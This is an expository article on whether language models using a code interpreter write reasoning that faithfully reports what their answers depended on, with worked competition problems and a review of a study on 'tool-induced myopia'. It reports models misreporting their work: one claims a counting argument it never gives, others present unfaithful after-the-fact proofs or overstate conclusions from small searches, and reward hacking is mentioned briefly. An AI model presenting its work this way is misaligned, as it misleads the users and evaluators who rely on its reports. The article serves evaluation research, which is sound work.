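# Faithfulness of written reasoning in language models that use a code interpreter, and how to detect over-reliance on its output

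## Reasoning with a code interpreter, and what faithfulness means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which makes it fluent at explaining a calculation but less dependable at carrying one out. Developers therefore often connect the model to a code interpreter, a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer, where the model runs Python it has written and reads the output. This can greatly increase the number of correct answers on competition mathematics. It also weakens the connection between the answer and the written reasoning, since a short program can return the right number while the text explains little about why it is right.

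Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reports what the answer actually depended on. A related worry is over-reliance, which means substituting tool output for a derivation or check that the conclusion needs. Using the tool is not itself a fault. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), which studies problems where Python is helpful but insufficient, expressly exempts a model that evaluates a determinant or finds a root by computer and supplies the necessary derivations. Sound use relies on computation for what it can establish and derives the rest. Over-reliance can be hard to distinguish from sound use because both can end in the same answer, and sometimes in much the same transcript.

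### Chain of thought and the interpreter loop

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model generates before its final answer. The term comes from a prompting method that Wei and colleagues introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The user puts a few examples, solved step by step, before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one such example, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample answer works through 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before it states 11. Later "reasoning models" generate long chains without any examples in the prompt. The written solution that the user finally gets may be a separate text, shorter and tidier than the chain.

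Tool-integrated reasoning alternates such text with code and execution results. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, write the procedure as a loop. Call the question Q, the model M, the sandbox E and the history of earlier turns H. At turn t:

```
(rₜ, cₜ) ~ M(Q, Hₜ₋₁)
oₜ = E(cₜ)
Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ together with (rₜ, cₜ, oₜ)
```

At each turn, the model writes text r and code c based on the question and the history. The sandbox runs the code and returns the output o. The triple (r, c, o) then joins the history for the next turn. The sign ~ means that the model samples its text, so a second run on the same question may produce a different program. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of more code, or when it reaches a turn limit.

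In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model generates a marker that closes a block of code, and generation pauses. Software sends the block to the sandbox and inserts the result or error message into the text between two other markers. Generation then resumes. The model thus receives the output as more text in its history, and nothing in the procedure fixes how much weight the model gives it when generating the next sentence. Xu and colleagues reproduce a trace in which the code returned 17, the correct answer to a problem about the squared distance from the origin to a curve, but the model answered 18, the figure it had reached in prose.

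McDonald's used to sell Chicken McNuggets in packs of 6, 9 and 20. Suppose a model with an interpreter is asked for the largest number of pieces that no combination of these packs adds up to. In r₁ it writes that a total n is possible when n = 6a + 9b + 20c for non-negative integers a, b and c, and that it will test every n up to 1,000. The code c₁ does this with nested loops and prints the largest n without a solution. The output o₁ is 43. The model could stop here and answer 43, which is correct.

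The model could instead continue. At turn 2 it might use the interpreter to find packs that make each total from 44 to 49, and get 4 × 6 + 20, 5 × 9, 6 + 2 × 20, 3 × 9 + 20, 8 × 6 and 9 + 2 × 20. Turn 3 needs no code. Every total above 49 is one of these six plus some number of 6-packs, so every total above 43 is possible. Chapman and O'Neill (2017), in *Factoring in the Chicken McNugget monoid*, prove the result the same way, starting from a table of small cases that they invite the reader to check by hand or by computer algebra. Both runs return 43, but only the longer one gives a reason to believe that 1,001 pieces, or 10 million, are possible.

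### From prompted programs to outcome rewards

The first systems had no loop between the model and the interpreter. For PAL, Gao and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, with a handful of examples whose steps were lines of Python, then ran the resulting program once, after the model had finished writing. The examples left out the final answers so that only the interpreter would supply them. This division of labour was meant to reduce arithmetic errors. When the team replaced a number in grade-school word problems with a random one of up to seven digits, PAL beat chain-of-thought prompting by about 40 percentage points. In 16 of the 25 cases they analysed, the chain of thought was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, which suggests that the larger numbers caused mistakes in the arithmetic rather than the plan. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and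 colleagues, 2022) also delegated computation to an interpreter and reported an average gain of around 12 percent over chain of thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained open models to alternate between written reasoning and code. They used GPT-4 to generate traces that alternated between text, programs and program output, and kept the roughly 16,000 that reached the correct answer without tool errors. They trained the models to imitate these traces, and later added more that had passed the same filter. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.6 percent on a standard set of competition problems with the written reasoning and 36.8 percent without it.

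Feng and colleagues say they turned to reinforcement learning because imitation tends to confine a model to the habits in its examples. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. ReTool begins with a round of imitation and continues with attempts that run code live. It uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An answer that matches the reference earns +1, and any other earns −1. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students, the resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 67 percent after 400 training steps. A version trained on text alone reached 40 percent after 1,080 steps. *VerlTool* (2025), another framework for training models with tools, gives 1 for a matching answer and −1.25 for any other. Neither reward includes a term for the written argument.

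This kind of reward is the same for a derivation and a lucky search if both reach the correct answer. Suppose the nugget problem is a training example and the model makes eight attempts, four of which give the correct answer, 43. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method that gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so all four correct attempts enter the update with an advantage of +1, even if one contains the argument about six totals in a row and another contains only a loop up to 1,000. A loop up to 50 would also get +1, but a loop up to 40 would return 37 and get −1. The reward therefore discourages careless searches only on problems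 where the carelessness changes the answer.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues write that this reward leads models to the correct solution "via valid reasoning and code execution", but the formula has no term for validity. It favors valid reasoning only where that produces right answers more often than the alternatives do, and on a problem with few cases, a loop over them may well be more dependable. Feng and colleagues kept the reward this simple to limit reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, since a fixed rule can check a final answer reliably.

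### Correctness, justification and faithfulness

Correctness is whether the answer is right. Justification is whether the written argument, read on its own, establishes the answer. Faithfulness is whether the text reports what the answer depended on. A solution with a correct answer can be justified or not, and faithful or not, in any combination. The examples below show four ways of presenting the answer 43, assuming a search produced it.

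| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | The solution reports the search, then shows that 44 to 49 are possible and that packs of 6 reach every larger total. | The solution is a polished proof, presented as the source of the answer, with no mention of the search. |
| **Unjustified** | "I searched up to 1,000 and found 43." | "By the standard formula, the answer is 43." |

The appeal to a formula gives a reader neither a valid reason for the answer nor a true account of how the model reached it. For two pack sizes a and b with no common factor, the largest total that cannot be made is ab − a − b, but Chapman and O'Neill note that no closed formula covers three or more sizes in general.

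The polished proof, which leaves out the search, is harder to judge. Mathematicians also experiment first and publish only the proof, and this is accepted practice. A reader who only wants to know whether 43 is right doesn't need to know about the search, but one who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem does, because a search might not reach far enough there.

Even the frank sentence about searching up to 1,000 is faithful only if the search produced the answer. The problem is well known, so the model may have learned its answer, 43, in training. In that case the loop may have changed nothing, and the transcript would look the same. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses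 the chain. They point out that whether the model uses its chain is a causal question, which has to be tested by changing the chain and seeing what happens to the answer.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also separates faithfulness from the quality of the argument, which it calls validity. A trace is valid in this sense when its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Justification, as defined above, requires more. For example, "Every total from 44 to 1,000 is possible, and 43 is not; the answer is 43" contains no false statement or contradiction, but it lacks the step that covers totals above 1,000.

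Much of the published evidence on interpreter use measures justification. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term "tool-induced myopia" for reasoning that narrows to what the tool can compute. They record how often the final answer is right, then examine the text of the correct solutions. They ask a judge model which of two solutions has fewer errors, count the steps of a reference solution that are missing, and have another model grade the steps one by one. Poor results on these three measures are evidence of gaps in the argument, but they do not show whether the text misreports where the answer came from. For example, a solution that openly reports that its answer came from enumerating cases could do badly on all three and still be faithful.

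### What outsiders can read

Outsiders face a further obstacle because the large commercial developers often withhold the chain of thought itself. Anthropic tells developers that the visible thinking text from its Claude models is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and a setting can suppress even the summary. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users see only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini, for safety reasons. Its gpt-oss models are an exception because anyone can download them. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who host these models to return the raw chain by default, while its own hosted models do not offer it.

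When only a summary of the model's reasoning is available, several inferences are unreliable. If a derivation is missing, the model may have skipped it or the summary may have left it out. If the summary mentions a proof but no search, the full chain may still contain both, in either order. Nobody outside the company can compare the written solution with the full chain, which is the comparison most likely to expose a proof that the model composed after the fact. Experiments that alter the chain and regenerate the answer require the full text and the ability to edit it. Reading the model's internal activations requires access to the weights, and Nwadike and colleagues observe that the developers of many frontier systems share neither weights nor activations.

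An evaluator can still examine the written solution, repeated runs with and without the tool and, where the provider returns them, the code and its outputs. Nwadike and colleagues suggest replaying logs of tool calls to compare what a model claims with what it did. For the nugget problem, such a log would show that the model ran a loop up to 1,000 that its solution doesn't mention, but not whether the model had already written "43" in its hidden text before the loop ran.

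Researchers have chosen which models to study based on these limits. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and scored the solutions the models returned. Jia and colleagues needed to block a model's access to parts of its own text and measure how sensitive the answer was to each word, so they used open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Direct evidence about what an answer depends on therefore tends to come from models far smaller than the ones most people use.

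## What a computation can and cannot establish in a mathematical argument

It is easier to check whether a written argument justifies its answer than to find out what the answer depended on, because a reader can do it without access to hidden text or model weights. When a solution includes a computation, the reader can compare what the output proves, assuming the code ran correctly, with what the solution concludes from it. Tool use is sound if the written steps justify everything in the conclusion that the output doesn't prove. Otherwise the solution over-relies on the output, as a solution to the nugget problem does if it stops after the loop up to 1,000.

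By this standard, the amount of code doesn't matter. A solution with one line of algebra and an hour of computation could still be sound if the algebra shows that the computation settles the question.

### Five kinds of computation

| Computation | What it proves | What the text still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | The value of an expression, or the solutions of an equation | Why the problem comes down to that expression or equation |
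| Witness or counterexample | Something exists, or a general claim is false | The object itself and, if the question asks for a maximum, a reason why nothing beats it |
| Exhaustive search | The claim, for every case in the range | A proof that the range contains every case that matters |
| Numerical approximation | The true value lies near the output, given a limit on the error | That limit, and a reason why the exact value follows |
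| Pattern in small cases | The claim, for those cases only | A proof of the general claim |

A calculation meant to be exact has to avoid rounding. Python stores whole numbers of any size exactly, but it rounds most decimals, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004 and a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 fails. Algebra packages avoid this rounding by treating fractions and roots as symbols.

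A witness is an object whose existence settles a question. A reader can check it without knowing how the model found it, so it is valid even if the program that printed it has bugs. For example, 341 disproves the rule that an integer n > 1 is prime exactly when it divides 2ⁿ − 2. The rule holds for every n from 2 to 340, but 341 is 11 × 31, and it divides 2³⁴¹ − 2. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 341. So does 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴, and therefore 2³⁴¹ leaves remainder 2.

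Numerical approximation can mislead even when many digits agree. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is not a whole number but has twelve nines after the decimal point. Standard floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a program that uses it can't distinguish this number from a whole number. An approximation can still form part of a proof. If a separate argument shows that the answer is a whole number, and the error is provably less than one half, rounding gives the exact value.

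Patterns are the weakest evidence, however many cases they cover. In 1919 George Pólya considered how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to any n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers seemed to have an odd count. C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that this fails somewhere. The first failure is at n = 906,150,257, so a loop over the first 900 million cases would have found no counterexample. A pattern is still a good way to decide what to try to prove, and Pólya urged students to learn guessing as well as proving.

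### Six consecutive integers

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues include shortened versions of three solutions that they judged to show tool-induced myopia. The first, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers Problem 1 of the 2017 Junior Balkan Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third.

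Call the integers n to n + 5. The model began by hand. It supposed that the two largest numbers form the third pair, with product (n + 4)(n + 5), and paired the other four in each of the three possible ways. This gave three quadratic equations, of which only n² − 3n − 18 = 0 has a positive whole-number solution, n = 6. The model then turned to a Python script that tried all 15 ways of forming pairs, for one n after another. The script found solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6:

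```
1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5
2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 7
6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11
```

The solution concludes that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are, but the script can't show that for values of n it never tried. One comparison closes the gap. The sum of two products is smallest when the pairs use the four smallest numbers and match the lowest of these with the highest. The third product is largest when it uses the two largest numbers. Any solution therefore satisfies

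```
n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) ≤ (n + 4)(n + 5)
            2n² + 6n + 2  ≤  n² + 9n + 20
           (n + 3)(n − 6) ≤  0
```

and n can't be more than 6. Art of Problem Solving's *2017 JBMO Problems/Problem 1*, a page on a wiki for competition mathematics, offers two solutions, and both limit n to 6. The first then lists the products that remain and compares them by hand. It shortens the work by noticing that the two multiples of 3 among the six numbers have to form a pair. Otherwise 3 would divide exactly two of the three products, and the equation couldn't balance. Enumeration is a normal part of human solutions too, once a bound has made the list finite.

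The following program tries every arrangement of the six numbers for each n up to a limit N. It prints 1, 2 and 6 for any N of 6 or more.

```
from itertools import permutations

for n in range(1, N + 1):
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f
           for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6))):
        print(n)
```

With N = 6 and the bound above, this completes a proof. Without the bound, it doesn't complete a proof even with N = 10,000, because every n above 10,000 remains unchecked. If two solutions contain the same code, with the same N and the same output, but only one derives n ≤ 6 in its text, only that one is sound.

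The inequality simplifies to n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, and Gemini was close because it had already written this quadratic with an equals sign. The interpreter could also have finished the problem without a bound. The 15 choices for the third pair and three ways to pair the other four numbers give 45 equations, each quadratic in n. Gemini had solved only three of them, but an algebra package can solve all 45 exactly, and together they cover every n.

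### The lame king

The second solution is by o4-mini. A "lame king" moves like a king in chess, except that it can't move straight up or down. It starts in the top-left cell of a 7 × 7 board and may not visit any cell twice. The problem asks for the largest number of cells it can visit, and the model's answer, 43, is correct.

The answer needs a path of 43 cells and a reason why no path is longer. To show that no path is longer, the model derived an inequality showing that a tour of all 49 cells would take at least 7 moves, which doesn't limit how long a path can be. The model then wrote that a "sharper" count rules out anything above 42 moves, but it didn't do the count. For the path, it referred to "a backtracking computer search" or an easy drawing, and printed nine of the 43 cells with dots between them.

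The missing upper bound has a short proof. Every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered columns, starting in an odd one. Columns 2, 4 and 6 contain 21 cells. The king must visit an even column between any two visits to odd columns, so it can visit at most 22 cells in odd columns, and at most 21 + 22 = 43 cells in total.

To reach 43, the king can zigzag down columns 1 and 2, up columns 3 and 4, and down columns 5 and 6, then step into column 7. The numbers below give the order of its visits.

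```
 1   2  27  28  29  30   .
 3   4  25  26  31  32   .
 5   6  23  24  33  34   .
 7   8  21  22  35  36   .
 9  10  19  20  37  38   .
11  12  17  18  39  40   .
13  14  15  16  41  42  43
```

A computer search could have supplied this grid, and the result would be just as good, because a reader can follow the numbers and check each step. But a search that finds a path of 43 cells and runs out of time before finding one of 44 does not prove the upper bound. To prove that 43 is the maximum, it would have to go through every possible path or rule out whole groups of them by argument.

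The solution also mentions the computer search only as one way a person might find the path. A reader can't tell whether the model ran such a search. Whether it did matters for faithfulness but doesn't affect the validity of the proof above.

### A formula from three values

In the third solution, Claude Opus 4 guesses from a pattern. Through any m points with different x-coordinates there is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. In this problem, a set of m points is "overdetermined" if a nonzero polynomial of degree at most m − 2 passes through all of them, as with three points on a sloping line. The task is to find the largest number of overdetermined subsets that a set of n points can have if the whole set is not overdetermined.

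After several failed attempts at the code, the model reported that its examples for n = 2, 3 and 4 reached 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n, and set out to verify the pattern. The formula gives 0, 1 and 4 for these cases, but so does (n − 2)². The two formulas differ at n = 5, where the first gives 11 and the second gives 9. The three values are also uncertain. For n = 4, a program that tries sets of points can only show that some set has 4 overdetermined subsets, and one of the infinitely many sets it never tried might have 5.

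One of the model's examples also doesn't meet the definition. The model counted the points (0, 0) and (2, 0) as overdetermined because a constant polynomial passes through both, but that constant is 0 and the problem requires a nonzero polynomial. Moving the points to (0, 1) and (2, 1) fixes the example. The mistake still shows that code can run without error and test the wrong condition.

The formula is still correct. A set of n points with different x-coordinates reaches it when n − 1 of them are at height 1 and the last is at another height. Any two or more of the first n − 1 points lie on the constant polynomial 1, so they form an overdetermined subset. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n such subsets, after leaving out the empty set and the n − 1 single points. No subset that includes the last point is overdetermined, because the polynomial would have to take the value 1 more often than its degree allows.

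The proof that no set does better starts from a set of m points, with m at least 3, that is not overdetermined. Suppose that removing either point A or point B leaves an overdetermined set. Each of these smaller sets then lies on a polynomial of degree at most m − 3. The two polynomials agree at the m − 2 points that the sets share, so they are the same polynomial. It passes through all m points, which contradicts the assumption that the original set is not overdetermined. So at most one of the m subsets with one point fewer is overdetermined. Applying this repeatedly from m = n downward, and counting how many larger sets each subset belongs to, shows that at most C(n − 1, m) subsets of size m are overdetermined, where C(n − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n − 1. Adding these bounds for m = 2 and above gives a total of at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n.

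This takes much more work than the one-line bound on six consecutive integers. Running the program for n = 5 or n = 6 would only have made rival formulas such as (n − 2)² less likely, without supplying any of this longer argument.

Models also guess from patterns when they have no interpreter. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants graded proofs that language models had written without computational tools for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The graders often saw a model check a few small cases and assert that the result holds in general. An interpreter makes small cases easier to check, so it may encourage this habit, but it isn't the only cause.

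### Computer-assisted proof

Mathematicians have accepted proofs that rest on computations far too long to do by hand. The best-known is the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one configuration from a list of well over a thousand. A computer then verified that no such map can contain any of them. Like the bound n ≤ 6, the list reduces a claim about infinitely many cases to a finite check.

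Some mathematicians at first rejected Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it themselves, and no person could do that for Appel and Haken's computation. The proof is now widely accepted, though some reservations remain. Georges Gonthier later led the effort to put it into a form that a computer can check in full.

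Surveyability is hardly a problem for the six integers. With n at most 6, there are 90 ways of forming pairs, and a patient reader could check them on paper. It is a larger problem when a written solution refers to a search but leaves out the code. Critics of Appel and Haken could write their own program and run it on the same configurations, whereas a reader of o4-mini's solution has no program, range or complete path.

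### Whether a contest answer needs a proof

One objection to this standard is that many contests don't ask for a proof. On the AIME, contestants submit a whole number from 0 to 999, and nobody grades their working. A model that finds the number by search has done what the contest asks, so anyone who calls its solution deficient is applying a stricter standard than the contest does. Petrov and colleagues accept that generalising from small cases may work well where only a number counts. The lame king problem seems to be this type, since it asks the solver to "compute" a maximum. The Junior Balkan olympiad, by contrast, expects a full written solution.

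A reply is that the short-answer format was a reasonable test only because contestants work by hand. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* makes a similar point. xAI, the developer of Grok, had published results with Python for the AIME and for HMMT, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT. The article argues that this is misleading because people are supposed to take both contests without a computer. A student with only a pencil who gives a hard-to-guess three-digit answer has probably derived it. The same answer is weaker evidence of a derivation when it comes from a model that can test a million cases in a second. *MathArena* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of newly released competition problems, likewise notes that correct answers may come from pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration.

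A correct answer is also stronger evidence of a valid argument for some models than for others. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to contest problems with correct final answers and had human judges decide whether the proofs were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When the proof also had to be valid, Gemini lost about 8 percent of its accuracy and o3 almost 30 percent, and only 59.5 percent of o3's answers came with a correct proof. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed about 90 percent of the time, so grading noise is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. The study describes no code interpreter, which suggests that the gap can arise without one.

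Final answers remain popular because they are easy to check. Judging the proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* took 13 experts four weeks. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that an attempt to build a benchmark from proof problems failed because strong models were too expensive to use as judges and cheaper ones were inaccurate or biased. Its benchmark instead uses final-answer problems and adds a separate check of the argument, on the grounds that an answer without a complete proof is of limited value to mathematicians.

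Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, take a middle position. Their platform, which grew out of *MathArena*, now includes final-answer questions from recent research papers, and since August 2026 models have been able to use Python and the mathematics system SageMath on them. The team concedes that models can answer such questions by shortcuts or guessing, but regards the scores as a strong signal of reasoning ability. It supports its question-writing method by reporting a correlation of 0.95 with the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of questions written by human experts. But FrontierMath also scores final answers, so the correlation doesn't show that either benchmark measures the ability to justify an answer. On the platform's September questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.5 percent on final answers to Claude Opus 5.5's 82.1 percent, but Opus led by 47.2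 to 35.8 percent on proofs that a computer checks. The team suggests that Opus may owe its lead to better coding, so the reversal may not reflect a difference in mathematical argument.

The argument also matters in practice, because someone who brings a model a new problem usually lacks the answer key that a contest has and must rely mainly on the argument to judge whether to believe the result. Habits from final-answer training can carry over to such problems. Petrov and colleagues saw many models put a final answer in a box, as their training had rewarded them for doing, on olympiad problems that called for a proof. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions of a problem, then rejected this conclusion and boxed the number 2.

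Stating the basis for an answer would settle part of the dispute. "43; a search found a path of this length and none longer" would be enough for a contest and wouldn't mislead anyone who wanted a proof. o4-mini's solution is at fault whichever standard is used, because it claims that a counting argument exists but doesn't give it. Some recent models are better in this respect. GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses on the August 2026 final-answer questions in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Such labels help readers decide what to check, as long as the model doesn't also attach them to most of its correct answers.

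## How written solutions change when a model can run code

The solutions about six integers, the lame king and overdetermined sets all come from one experiment, in which seven models worked on the same competition problems with and without a code interpreter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues released the study in November 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language technology. With the interpreter, the models got more answers right on average, but the arguments behind their correct answers scored slightly worse. The team concludes that access to the interpreter causes tool-induced myopia. The data support this better for some models than for others, and parts of the experiment's design could also have lowered the scores.

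### PyMath and its four measures

The team needed problems where code helps but isn't enough on its own. It started with 3,472 competition problems from four collections and asked GPT-5 whether Python would be useful for each one and whether Python alone would be enough. The benchmark, PyMath, consists of the 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient. Most of them (1,448) come from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection from which the team had kept only the harder problems. The team used 1,000 problems for the experiment and the rest to train a model to rely less on the interpreter. When the interpreter was available, each model chose whether to run code.

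Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems a model answers correctly. The team also scored the written solutions on three measures, but only when the final answer was correct, so that a failed attempt wouldn't count as a change in how a model reasons.

For the win rate, GPT-5 compared two solutions to the same problem, one from each version of a model, presented in random order. It scored each solution from 0 to 5 on four types of error: logical errors, unjustified assumptions, a wrong choice of strategy (labeled "creativity" in the rubric), and algebra or arithmetic mistakes. The solution with the lower average score won, and ties went to the one with clearer reasoning.

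The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that are missing from the model's solution. GPT-5 split the reference into its smallest separate claims, or steps, and marked each one present or absent, counting an equivalent deduction as present. If the model's solution contains six of a reference's ten steps, the miss rate is 40 percent.

The last measure comes from a process reward model, which is trained to score a solution one step at a time, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The team used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 800,000 annotated mathematical steps, and combined its step scores into a score for the whole solution. This measure needs no reference solution. But because the model scores steps separately, it can give every step a high score even when the argument leaves out something essential, such as the totals above 1,000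 in the nugget problem.

### Results for seven models

The table gives the team's results in percent. Each arrow runs from the figure without the interpreter to the figure with it.

| Model | Correct answers | Reference steps missed | Process score | Comparisons won by the tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
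| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Mean | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

The miss rate rose for all seven models, which makes it the most consistent result, but the mean rise was small. On a ten-step reference solution, the models would miss 4.9 steps instead of 4.6. Even without code, they left out nearly half of the reference steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

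The process score fell by 5.6 points on average, and Claude Opus 4 accounts for about half of that. Its score dropped by 20 points, yet GPT-5 judged Claude's solutions with the tool better in 58.6 percent of comparisons, so the two measures evidently track different things. GPT-4.1-mini also had a far higher process score than GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. The team's explanation is that process reward models work poorly on the long, self-correcting solutions of stronger models. If so, some of the drop could reflect a change of style, since solutions that use code may read differently from the ones the scorer was trained on.

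To check the process score, the team took pairs of solutions that had both passed, deleted random steps from each and scored them again. With a fifth of the steps removed, the verdicts on the original and shortened versions still agreed 81 percent of the time. This suggests the comparison is stable, but agreement would also be high if the scorer failed to detect missing steps, which is the fault that matters most here.

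The study's most quoted figure comes from its abstract, which says that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". This figure is based on the ratio of GPT-4.1-mini's win rates, 58.6 percent without the tool and 41.4 percent with it, which is 1.415. The gap is 17 percentage points, the largest in that direction among the seven models. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4 won 42 percent more often *with* the tool. On average, the versions without tools won about 10 percent more often. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a post from the team's own laboratory, says at one point that models without tools "outperform" the others by up to 41.5 percent, which a reader could easily take for a difference in quality.

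Some of these margins could also be due to chance. GPT-4.1 gave 246 correct answers without the tool and 270 with it. If the judge compared only problems that both versions had solved, there were at most 246 comparisons, and the sampling error would be about 6 points either way. A result of 54.4 to 45.6 could then occur even if the judge had no preference.

GPT-5, the judge, preferred the solutions written with the tool for only two models, o4-mini (barely) and Claude Opus 4. These two also gained the most accuracy, 19.3 and 12.5 points, while the other five gained 1.3 points on average. The study therefore doesn't show that models simply trade good arguments for correct answers, though the miss rate and the process score still worsened for these two models.

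GPT-5 also labelled the types of error in each solution. With the interpreter, algebra and arithmetic mistakes became less common, but errors of logic, assumption and strategy increased for nearly every model, and fewer solutions were free of errors. This fits the idea that models hand the calculation to the interpreter and skip the reasoning around it. It could also fit a simpler explanation, that the interpreter lets a model finish problems it only half understands. Without code, an arithmetic slip might have led to a wrong answer on such a problem, and the solution would have been excluded from the comparison.

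### Tool calls and code complexity

The gap between the versions with and without tools tended to widen as the number of tool calls increased. The team grouped solutions with 0 to 3 calls, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. In the groups with more calls, the judge more often preferred the version without tools, and the miss rate was generally higher and the process score generally lower. The last group sometimes broke the pattern, which the team attributes to the small sample.

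Tool use could produce a trend like this by damaging the argument, but so could difficulty. A hard problem may cause a model both to run more code and to write a worse solution. Comparing two solutions to the same problem removes only part of this effect. A model that makes 12 calls in a run is often having trouble with the problem, and a fresh attempt might well go more smoothly, with or without an interpreter. One could separate these explanations by running each problem many times with a randomly chosen limit on the number of calls.

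A model may also call the interpreter to check reasoning it has already done. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of inefficient tool use, describes "confirmatory" calls in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open-weight model, used Python this way. Counting calls does not distinguish these checks from searches that replace a proof.

The lowest group also includes solutions with no calls. GPT-5 ran code on 73.7 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4 on 99.8 percent, but the models that don't generate long chains of thought ran it much less often, so many of their solutions in the tool condition were written without running any code. The averages in the table understate the harm to the argument if running code causes it, but not if merely having an interpreter available changes how a model writes.

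Code complexity seems to have little effect on the miss rate. The team compared the miss rate with the average length of the code blocks and with their cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program's branches and loops. Correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.26 across the models, and none was statistically significant. This result makes sense if over-reliance depends on the written conclusions drawn from the output.

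### How far to trust the filter and the judge

GPT-5 selected the problems, judged the solutions and was one of the seven models tested. To check the selection, two authors labelled 40 random problems by hand. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2 percent (16 of 21) of the problems it had classed as "helpful but not sufficient". With so few problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 89 percent. Code may completely settle some of the problems on which they did not both agree with GPT-5. A solution to one of those that runs the code and reports the output could be sound, but it would still lose marks for leaving out the derivation in the reference solution.

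Language models have known weaknesses as judges of proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared the marks of an automatic grader based on o3 with those of human experts. The grader misjudged 28.9 percent of o3's own solutions and at most 23.3 percent of those from any other model. It also gave too much credit to proofs that looked complete because they had the expected sections and lemmas, and it sometimes treated a fatal gap as a minor omission.

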